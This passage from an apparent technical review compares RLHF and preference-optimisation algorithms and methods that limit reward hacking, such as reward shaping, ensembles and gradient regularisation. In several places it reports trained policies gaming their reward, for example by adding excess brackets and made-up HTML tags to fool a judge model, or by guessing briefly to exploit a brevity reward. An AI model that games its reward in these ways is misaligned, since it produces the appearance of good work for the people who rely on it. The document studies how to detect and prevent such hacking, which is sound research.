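Even a shared reward model can favour some algorithms. Bradley–Terry training leaves the scores for each prompt free to shift by a constant offset. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that changing these offsets changes PPO's updates but not DPO's. PPO is affected because its value function has to learn the offsets. GRPO and RLOO compare responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels for them too. Subtracting the reference model's mean score on each prompt before training would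 remove this disadvantage for PPO.

Tuning effort should also be equal. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) describes most offline preference methods as highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Its search covered three values of λ for DPO, and 12 combinations of λ and the length penalty for R-DPO, a variant that adds this penalty. A larger search raises a method's best score on average even if the extra settings are no better, just as choosing among more checkpoints does. If random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 3 equally good settings will score about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 12 about 1.6.

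The evaluator should give every method the same number of tuning runs and choose each method's best run using prompts outside the final test. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO by win rate on held-out prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, without looking at scores on its test set, AlpacaEval.

Comparing only final checkpoints confuses how good an algorithm is with when its training was stopped. It is better to plot the reward and the independent score for every checkpoint, once against KL and once against computing time. Both plots are necessary because, as Gao and colleagues found, some algorithms use far more KL than others to reach the same reward.

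*VERPO* (2026) illustrates how to match computing time. It timed the training steps of four reinforcement learning methods on the same hardware, set the budget at the time GRPO needed for 200 steps, and scored each other method at the saved checkpoint nearest that budget. VERPO, the paper's own method, completed 94 steps on average and reached 50.3% accuracy, against 47.9% for GRPO. At an equal number of steps, VERPO would have had about twice as much computing time as GRPO. Another method, SDPO, averaged 18.2% and scored 0.2% on one of the five tasks, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the algorithm.

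### Sampling error, paired tests and seeds

If a policy wins a share p of its comparisons on m independent prompts, the standard error of its win rate is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a 50% win rate on 256 prompts, this is √(0.25/256) = 0.031, or 3.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 44% to 56%. The gap between two such win rates has a standard error of 3.1 × √2 = 4.4 points if they come from separate sets of prompts, so a lead of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence that one policy is better. Reducing the standard error of a single win rate to 1 point takes 2,500 prompts.

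A paired test gets more out of the same data. Suppose a judge compares policies X and Y with the same reference answers on the same 256 prompts:

| | Y wins | Y loses |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | 122 | 28 |
| X loses | 12 | 94 |

X wins 58.6% of its comparisons and Y wins 52.3%. If these were independent samples from equally good policies, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts where X and Y had different results. X won on 28 of these and Y on 12. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The other 216 prompts were easy for both policies or hard for both, so they mostly add noise to the unpaired comparison.

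The same idea works for reward scores. The evaluator subtracts one policy's score from the other's on each prompt, then calculates the standard error of those differences. The subtraction also cancels the reward model's offsets.

A test on prompts compares only two trained models, and training again with another random seed gives a different model. In Li's experiments, two DPO runs of the same 3-billion-parameter model, differing only in their seed, scored 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K, so a paper with a single run could have reported either score.

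Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points, with three seeds each. The standard error from variation between seeds is only 0.5 points, but all runs were tested on the same 1,319 questions, and the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 1.9 points. A paired analysis could reduce this second error.

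It is also worth checking that changing the seed affects the training run. Li at first got identical accuracy from nearly every seed because a standard PyTorch component was ordering the data with its own default seed. This bug produced error bars of zero.

### Scoring DPO on the reward measurement

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss uses λ log(π/π_ref) as an *implicit reward*. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this reward is exactly λ · KL(π‖π_ref), so a plot of it rises as the policy drifts from the reference, whether or not the answers improve.

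The average implicit reward over the preferred responses in the dataset instead falls as the policy drifts from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those same responses first. The average is then close to −λ · KL(π_ref‖π). One average can therefore rise while the other falls in the same training run, and both mainly measure drift.

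Another option is to count how often the implicit reward ranks held-out preference pairs correctly. Rafailov and colleagues compared this accuracy with win rates and found little or no relationship for DPO. One variant showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

The evaluator should sample responses from the DPO policy and score them with an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did. Because PPO trained on that model's scores, it would be fairer to score both policies with a second reward model, trained on the same pairs with a different seed.

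### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO can overoptimise despite having no reward model to exploit. They also tested two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, using seven values of λ. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

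For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. The decline was mildest with IPO and worst in the smallest model. With a weak KL penalty, performance often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. A length penalty changed the curves but didn't prevent the decline, so longer answers don't fully explain it either.

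Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so any one point on these curves is unreliable, but the pattern across so many runs is much stronger evidence. The exact shape of the curves is less certain, because Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well and a quadratic in √KL fitted them about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss leaving too much undetermined. In the four-response example, suppose the preference data compare only A, B and C. At λ = 1, the loss is lowest when their probabilities are in the ratio 0.18 : 0.30 : 0.52, regardless of how much probability D has. If D has none, mean quality is 1.33. If D has half, mean quality is 0.5 × 1.33 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.33. The data don't determine D's probability, so it depends on how the network generalises. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, training with each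 of the three losses moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the data.

PPO would at least sample D and receive a score for it. If the reward model overrates D, PPO makes the problem worse. If the score is right, PPO learns to avoid D, a correction that ordinary DPO never gets.

### Two early comparisons

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of methods on all three kinds of outcome. They scored responses to 1,000 test prompts with the training reward model, had GPT-4 judge them against reference responses, and measured fluency and diversity as signs of an alignment tax. They also tested RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward. RLOO and RAFT used four samples per prompt in these results. The length and perplexity figures are for the Llama models.

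| Method | Win rate, TL;DR (Pythia) | Win rate, HH-RLHF (Pythia) | Win rate, HH-RLHF (Llama) | Mean length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 | 27.6 |
| RAFT | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 | 30.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 | 27.2 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 | 33.8 |

With 1,000 prompts, the gap between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points. RLOO's lead over RAFT on Llama could therefore easily be due to chance, but its 32-point lead over PPO is too large for that. However, the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, so the PPO run may have gone badly. GPT-4's judgments may also have been biased toward longer answers.

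Experiments that changed one part of PPO at a time are better evidence about the algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues got higher reward the less they let PPO rely on its value function. Removing clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss, did no harm. They argue that PPO's safeguards were designed for policies trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens.

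The study measured only perplexity and diversity and ran no ability tests, so it gives little evidence on retained ability. PPO had the highest diversity on one measure, probably because its answers were too short to repeat many words. Ahmadian and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its test reward, which could have favoured checkpoints that hacked the reward, and they state that they did not study overoptimisation.

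Wu and colleagues' comparison shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. They tested PPO, an online version of DPO, and their own method, P3O, which learns from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. On TL;DR, DPO's KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. On HH-RLHF, they directly compared responses from each method's highest-reward checkpoint. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O by the reward model's scores, but only 45.4% by GPT-4's judgments.

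DPO had a slightly higher mean reward and a much higher KL, so Wu and colleagues concluded that reward win rates have to be adjusted for KL to match GPT-4's. The simplest adjustment is to compare checkpoints with similar KL. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Their reward curves for this dataset used 280 prompts, and if the win rate used the same number, 45.4% would be only 1.5 standard errors below 50%.

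### Online and offline training

In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses, a reward model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the usual DPO loss. Iterative DPO does the same in rounds. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places such methods between offline DPO and reinforcement learning. They still learn from preference pairs, but the pairs come from the policy's current outputs. They can do little to reinforce good answers that the policy rarely generates.

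Online training usually outperforms offline training. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that online training can reach higher performance but takes more computing time and is less stable, and that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that online and hybrid methods clearly outperform purely offline ones on three chat benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

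These comparisons may give the online methods extra information, because a reward model labels their new responses. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) avoided part of this problem by using the same judge to label the offline pairs and supply the online rewards. Online training still won in all four combinations of two losses and two model sizes. At 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rates were 85.5% for online training and 81.0% for offline training. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so this gap is more than twice its standard error. But according to the paper, online training may not win when developers have only human-labelled pairs, because they must first train a reward model, which will have errors.

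Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between online and offline training. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises experiments by Tang and colleagues in which online training did better with the same loss, and larger models did not close the gap. The offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing good ones. The paper attributes online training's advantage to the wider coverage of on-policy data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead cites the same work as evidence that the coverage and quality of offline data can't convincingly explain the gap. It proposes that the cause is regularisation on offline data, which restrains the policy only on the responses in that data and not on what the policy has since learned to write.

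*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) uses controlled experiments to trace much of iterative DPO's advantage to its explicit preference model. An offline method that distilled such a model into the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO and took 42% less training time. Part of the benefit attributed to fresh samples may therefore come from the preference model. A clean test would need four runs, pairing old and new responses with both the original labels and labels from the preference model. This would be expensive because people would have to label the new responses.

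### Rankings that change with model size

Li compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems. Unlike DPO, SimPO uses no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
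| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, token-level | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the two smaller models and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale. Unlike the other runs, the 7B runs trained only a small adapter, but using an adapter made no detectable difference at 3 billion parameters.

Much of the reversal seems to come from the format of the answers. The scores above require a specific format. With a more flexible grader, SimPO's 7B score falls by 4.9 points to 80.9% and the fine-tuned model's rises by 3.9 points to 80.3%, so the 9-point gap shrinks to 0.6 points. Li describes this effect as the mechanism behind the reversal, which is too generous because SimPO's lead depends on the grader. The 7B results also have the seed bug, so each is effectively a single run.

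In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 other preference losses with five seeds each. If all 19 were as good as DPO, independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 62% of the time. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.05/19 = 0.0026. None of the 19 losses beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

The experiment is too imprecise to support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so another method with a similar spread would need a true lead of roughly 7 or 8 points for this test to detect it reliably. ORPO, which combines a preference term with supervised fine-tuning, led by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013. Each variant ran with its published default settings, so some of the low scores may reflect poor tuning.

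The ability results are clearer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande before training, and between 59.0% and 59.5% after training with each method reported. The RLOO run described earlier lost 14 to 18 points on the same tests. Li's runs were short and used a low learning rate, so how much training changes a model probably matters more here than which algorithm is used.

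### One judge, five qualities

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured five qualities instead of a single win rate: factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity, and proactivity (offering a helpful alternative when refusing a harmful request). They trained Llama-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They also tested best-of-16 with PPO's reward model. A larger Llama model judged most of the qualities, and people agreed with it on 98.4% of safety judgements and 84.8% of proactivity judgements.

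No method was best on every measure. DPO and KTO did best on factuality with unfamiliar prompts, while PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity. DPO produced long answers, which helped in offering alternatives to harmful requests but made ordinary answers wordy.

The largest differences were in safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful prompts from two datasets outside its training data.

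| Method | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The supervised model had no safety data, so its position is not evidence about supervised learning as a method. Best-of-16 drew its candidates from that model and could choose a refusal only if one of the 16 responses was one. PPO used the same reward model but could learn to refuse more often.

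Janiak and colleagues tuned only the KL penalty for PPO, keeping KL below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level. They ran the other methods at fixed settings without a matching KL limit. The comparison therefore shows how these particular models behaved, but a different λ could have changed how the methods ranked.

### KLQ, PPO and maximum entropy

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with KLQ, a method that learns how valuable each possible next token is and derives the policy from those values. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, the two methods had similar curves of reward against KL on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. However, GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every KL penalty tested.

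That preference came from 32 prompts per dataset, each judged in both orders. If the 64 judgements were independent, a 50% win rate would have a standard error of 6.3 points. Two judgements of the same pair are not independent, so the true standard error could be as high as 8.8 points. The published intervals cover only 80%. The same 32 prompts were also used at every penalty, so the repeated wins are weaker confirmation than wins on new prompts would be. However, KLQ did well even though the default settings had been tuned for PPO. Early tests suggested that KLQ benefits from its value function, in contrast to Ahmadian and colleagues' finding for PPO.

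Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, kept the algorithm, RLOO, and changed the objective. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, so that the policy optimises

r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the length of the response and β sets the size of the bonus. SimPO is closely related to an offline version of this objective. Unlike the KL penalty, the bonus rewards any improbable response and has no reference point to pull a drifting policy back.

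On TL;DR, RLOO with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the bonus in place of the KL penalty, Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised at 10⁻⁶ but were stable at 10⁻⁷. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at the lower rates, for all six values of β tested. The stable 1-billion-parameter runs did about as well without the bonus, so the bonus did not cause their stability.

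The middle size did worst, which is odd, and Çağatan and Akgün warn that this could be run-to-run variation because they used one seed per setting. The failure of the objective is better established than the effect of size. They searched many values of β, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. Reversing the sign of the bonus also prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the bonus itself was part of the problem. The reversal did not prevent overoptimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

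### Where the rankings agree and reverse

The studies mostly agree that simpler policy-gradient methods can match PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE and RLOO outperformed it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO and PPO performed similarly on one task, and that which one ranked higher depended on the summary measure. RLOO and GRPO also seem interchangeable in at least one setting. In a small test on models that operate computers, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports average scores of 65.7% for RLOO and 65.3% for GRPO, and does not claim that either is better.

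The ranking of PPO and DPO varies between studies. DPO was far ahead of PPO on HH-RLHF in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama models, level with it on TL;DR, and behind it on BeaverTails in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests. Neither the HH-RLHF nor the BeaverTails result is strong evidence about the algorithms themselves, because a poor PPO run probably explains much of the first, and PPO was trained against the same reward model that scored the second.

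Online training's lead over offline methods is more consistent, but not universal. Li's version of GRPO was slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion parameters and cost 46 times as much as the offline methods. The lead also depends on the quality of the reward signal, so some of it comes from the data. The best evidence that the algorithm or objective matters comes from experiments that changed one component and kept the rest fixed, such as Ahmadian and colleagues' changes to PPO and Çağatan and Akgün's replacement of the KL penalty.

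None of the studies below combined reward curves with ability benchmarks, so they can't show which algorithm keeps the most ability for a given gain in quality.

| Study | Methods | Reward | Independent score | Retained ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, RAFT, DPO | Yes, except DPO | GPT-4 win rate | Fluency and diversity only | RLOO best; PPO far behind on HH-RLHF |
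| Wu and colleagues | PPO, online DPO, P3O | Yes, against KL | GPT-4 win rate | No | P3O most efficient; DPO gains reward at a higher KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO, SLiC | Implicit reward only | GPT-4 win rate | No | All overoptimise, IPO least |
| Janiak and colleagues | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO, best-of-16 | No | Five qualities, mostly scored by a judge | No | Order depends on the quality |
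| Brown and colleagues | PPO, KLQ | Yes, against KL | GPT-4o mini win rate | No | Equal on reward; judge prefers KLQ |
| Çağatan and Akgün | RLOO with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus | Yes, with KL | GPT-4o mini win rate | No | KL penalty more stable |
| Li | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and 19 variants, GRPO variants | No | Verified maths answers | Three benchmarks | Order changes with model size and grader; ability flat |

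## Comparing methods meant to limit reward hacking and forgetting

Developers can try to limit reward hacking and forgetting by changing the reward, the update rule, the policy's weights or the preference data. Most papers on these methods compare a new method with a baseline at the end of training, so the new method can have a large lead just because the baseline trained for too long and collapsed.

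### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An obvious repair for a faulty reward model is to train several and average their scores. Suppose each of k models has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.6 of its original value, and adding more models can't bring it below half. Worst-case optimisation instead uses the lowest score from any model, so a single accurate model can block an exploit even if the others score it highly.

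In the four-response example, both approaches fail when all the reward models overrate D. If one of five models overrates D at 4 and the others correctly score it at −2, its average score is −0.8, and the optimal policy at λ = 1 gives D about 0.2% of the time. If four models overrate D, its average is 2.8 and the policy gives it 5.7% of the time, though its lowest score is still −2. If all five overrate D, both the average and the minimum are 4, and the policy gives D 16.7% of the time, as it did with one reward model.

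An ensemble's members are likely to share errors because they usually start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs. The reference model rarely produces D, so the pairs contain few examples of it, and training again with another random seed doesn't add any. If the labellers favoured confident but wrong answers, every member will learn to favour them too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but correlated errors could persist.

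An ensemble also has to run every reward model on every response. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. The averaged model can still make an error that all of the original models share.

### Shaping the reward with a sigmoid

Fu and colleagues propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which keeps the reward model and transforms its scores. For each prompt, the reference model writes M responses and the reward model scores them. A response from the policy with score r then earns

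r_RL = (1/M) Σₘ σ(r − r_ref,m).

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response beats one of the reference responses, so the shaped reward is a predicted win rate between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, about 0.10 at a lead of 2 and 0.02 at a lead of 4. An increase in score therefore raises the reward most early in training and very little once a response is far ahead. Fu and colleagues argue that very high scores are the most likely to come from hacking and also make the returns harder for PPO's value function to predict.

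In the four-response example, with many reference responses, the shaped rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.35, 0.57, 0.76 and 0.95. D's lead over C, which equaled C's lead over A before shaping, is now about half of it. The highest mean quality in a sweep of λ rises from 0.89 to 1.14. But D still has the highest reward, so a policy trained with a weak enough penalty will still give D almost every time. Shaping has no effect on best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses.

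For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses for two epochs, trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, and ran PPO for one epoch. They compared PAR with plain PPO and seven other methods:

- WARM used the averaged weights of five reward models.
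- ODIN split the reward into a part related to length and a part related to quality, and trained only on the second.
- Reg added a penalty on large values when training the reward model.
- Meanstd, Clip and Minmax rescaled or limited the scores using running statistics.
- LSC took the logarithm of a sigmoid after subtracting a high percentile of the reference scores.

DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates below are against the fine-tuned model and adjusted for length. The MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

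| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Meanstd | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

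The 70-point gap between PAR and plain PPO arises because every row uses the checkpoint after one epoch, by which point the plain PPO model has badly degraded and the PAR model has not. Fu and colleagues state that PAR brings only a limited gain in the win rate of the best checkpoint, so the gap isn't evidence that PAR can produce a much better model than PPO. PAR's main benefit is that a developer can stop at almost any point over a long stretch of training and still get a good model.

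The plain PPO run also used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). In separate runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, but the benchmark table omits PPO with the stronger penalty, so it can't show how much of PAR's advantage a well-tuned penalty would have matched.

Clip failed even though it limits the reward, probably because its limits follow the running mean of the scores and so rise as the policy scores higher. PAR compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so its ceiling does not move. PAR's lead of 3.8 points over Minmax is less certain, because the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points on the benchmark's 805 prompts. The methods differed more clearly after a second epoch, when the win rates of Minmax and WARM declined while PAR's stayed high.

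The sigmoid did much worse when the score was not centred, but one reference response worked about as well as ten for centring it. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted win rate tracked the judge's only up to about 0.8, so predictions above that level are a useful warning sign in any run.

### Four base models and four algorithms

The second set of experiments used HH-RLHF and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. It added A2C (advantage actor–critic), an older method related to PPO that also trains a value function but doesn't use clipping. DPO has no explicit reward to shape, so it served only as a comparison.

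| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Plain version hacks after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving and beats DPO | Plain version falls to 40%; PAR stays near 74% | Both stable, slightly above DPO |
| Gemma2-9B | Plain version falls to 0%; PAR stable | Plain version falls from about 50% to 0%; PAR improves a little | Both decline slightly late in training; DPO ends highest |
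| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain version collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable, but below DPO | Plain version falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62%, DPO near 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both improve gradually | Both stable with little improvement; DPO reaches 77% | Plain version ends near 84%, PAR near 81% |

PAR helped most in PPO and A2C runs that would otherwise have collapsed. It helped much less with GRPO, which has no value function. This suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the value function rather than from making the reward more accurate. In the Llama run with GRPO, the clearest case of hacking without a collapse, PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The 3-point difference on Qwen is within the margin of error for a test with 256 prompts.

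Two authors also judged 200 pairs of responses from the PAR run on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs. The sample contained no responses from plain PPO, so it doesn't test how well GPT-5-nano judges hacked answers.

Developers who combine several rewards can also reduce the weight of the one that is easiest to exploit. Li and colleagues found that this delays the point at which the easy reward dominates but doesn't change the end result of training. With the brevity reward described earlier, a short guess gets a higher average reward than a full solution whenever the weight on brevity is greater than the chance of solving the problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, guessing gets more reward even at a weight of 0.1, so a single weight can't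 suit both easy and hard problems.

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty improved the win rate, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not measurably improve gold reward. These results are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL, while Fu and colleagues compared them after the same amount of training. A penalty that only slows the policy's drift does not change the curve of quality against KL, but the run ends at a lower KL, before quality has fallen. Early stopping would have much the same effect.

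Fu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a KL penalty can also fail if the reward model makes rare but very large errors. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the mean reward but only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. A bounded reward such as PAR's prevents this particular failure.

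*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that a larger coefficient generally reduced changes in the model's alignment, whether they were harmful or beneficial. A small change after penalised training therefore doesn't show that the penalty prevented only harmful changes.

Constrained RLHF replaces the fixed penalty on drift with a limit. Fu and colleagues describe it as restricting optimisation to the region where the reward model is reliable. In the four-response example, a ceiling of about 1.33 on the mean proxy reward would stop training near the peak in quality. But finding that ceiling requires an independent score, because the proxy curve doesn't show where quality peaks.

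### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. In theory this should weaken the protection against hacking. The first round leads to a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/λ). If the second round uses that policy as its reference and reaches the optimum, the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/λ), the same as one round with λ halved. Two rounds at λ = 1 in the four-response example would therefore produce the policy at λ = 0.5, whose mean quality is −0.85.

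Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets usually helped. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label the preference data and score the results. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summaries above the reference summaries. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during DPO.

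| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO with fixed KL penalty | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues swept the penalty weight λ for Pythia 1B and found no value that matched the resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. They also found that late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient became smaller and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They concluded that resets help because the extra training settles the policy in a flat region of the reward, where small changes to the weights barely affect the score.

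Their explanation is that many exploits are sharp peaks. A strange string of brackets might fool a judge, for example, while almost the same answer without them scores badly. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. Gradient regularisation therefore penalises steepness directly by maximising

E[r] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the mean proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference to steer the update towards flatter regions. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer.

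Ackermann and colleagues compared this method, used without a KL penalty, with the alternatives on Qwen 2.5 models. The first column of the table below gives win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The other columns give verified accuracy on GSM8K maths problems after training on either a rule-based reward or scores from a small language model that could see the correct answer.

| Regularisation | AlpacaFarm, 3B | Maths, rule reward, 0.5B | Maths, judge reward, 0.5B | Maths, judge reward, 1.5B |
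|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge-reward results are the best evidence that regularisation limits hacking, because a program checked the final answers. Without regularisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while the policy learned to add excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularisation kept accuracy 12 to 17 points higher than the KL penalty did. The smaller model started at 3.0% accuracy, which suggests that it often used the wrong format, so part of its improvement in every row may come from better formatting.

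The AlpacaFarm results are less independent because GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences that trained the reward model and also judged the final responses. An error in its preferences could therefore raise both the reward model's score and the judge's score. Across repeated runs at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularisation had its largest advantage with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

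The method could also fail on errors that aren't sharp. If a reward model gives slightly more points for every extra sentence, reward rises steadily with length, and flatness offers no obvious protection against this. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat but wrong maximum could attract the policy, although they didn't observe this. Their proof also assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between responses, and text doesn't directly provide either.

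One experiment, on the MATH set of competition problems, comes close to measuring forgetting. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group went from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline without regularisation as a form of reward hacking, but it seems equally accurate to call it a loss of recently learned skill on hard problems.

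### Averaging and resetting weights

Forgetting can also be reduced after training has finished. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged each weight of the model before RLHF, θ₀, with the same weight afterwards, θ:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

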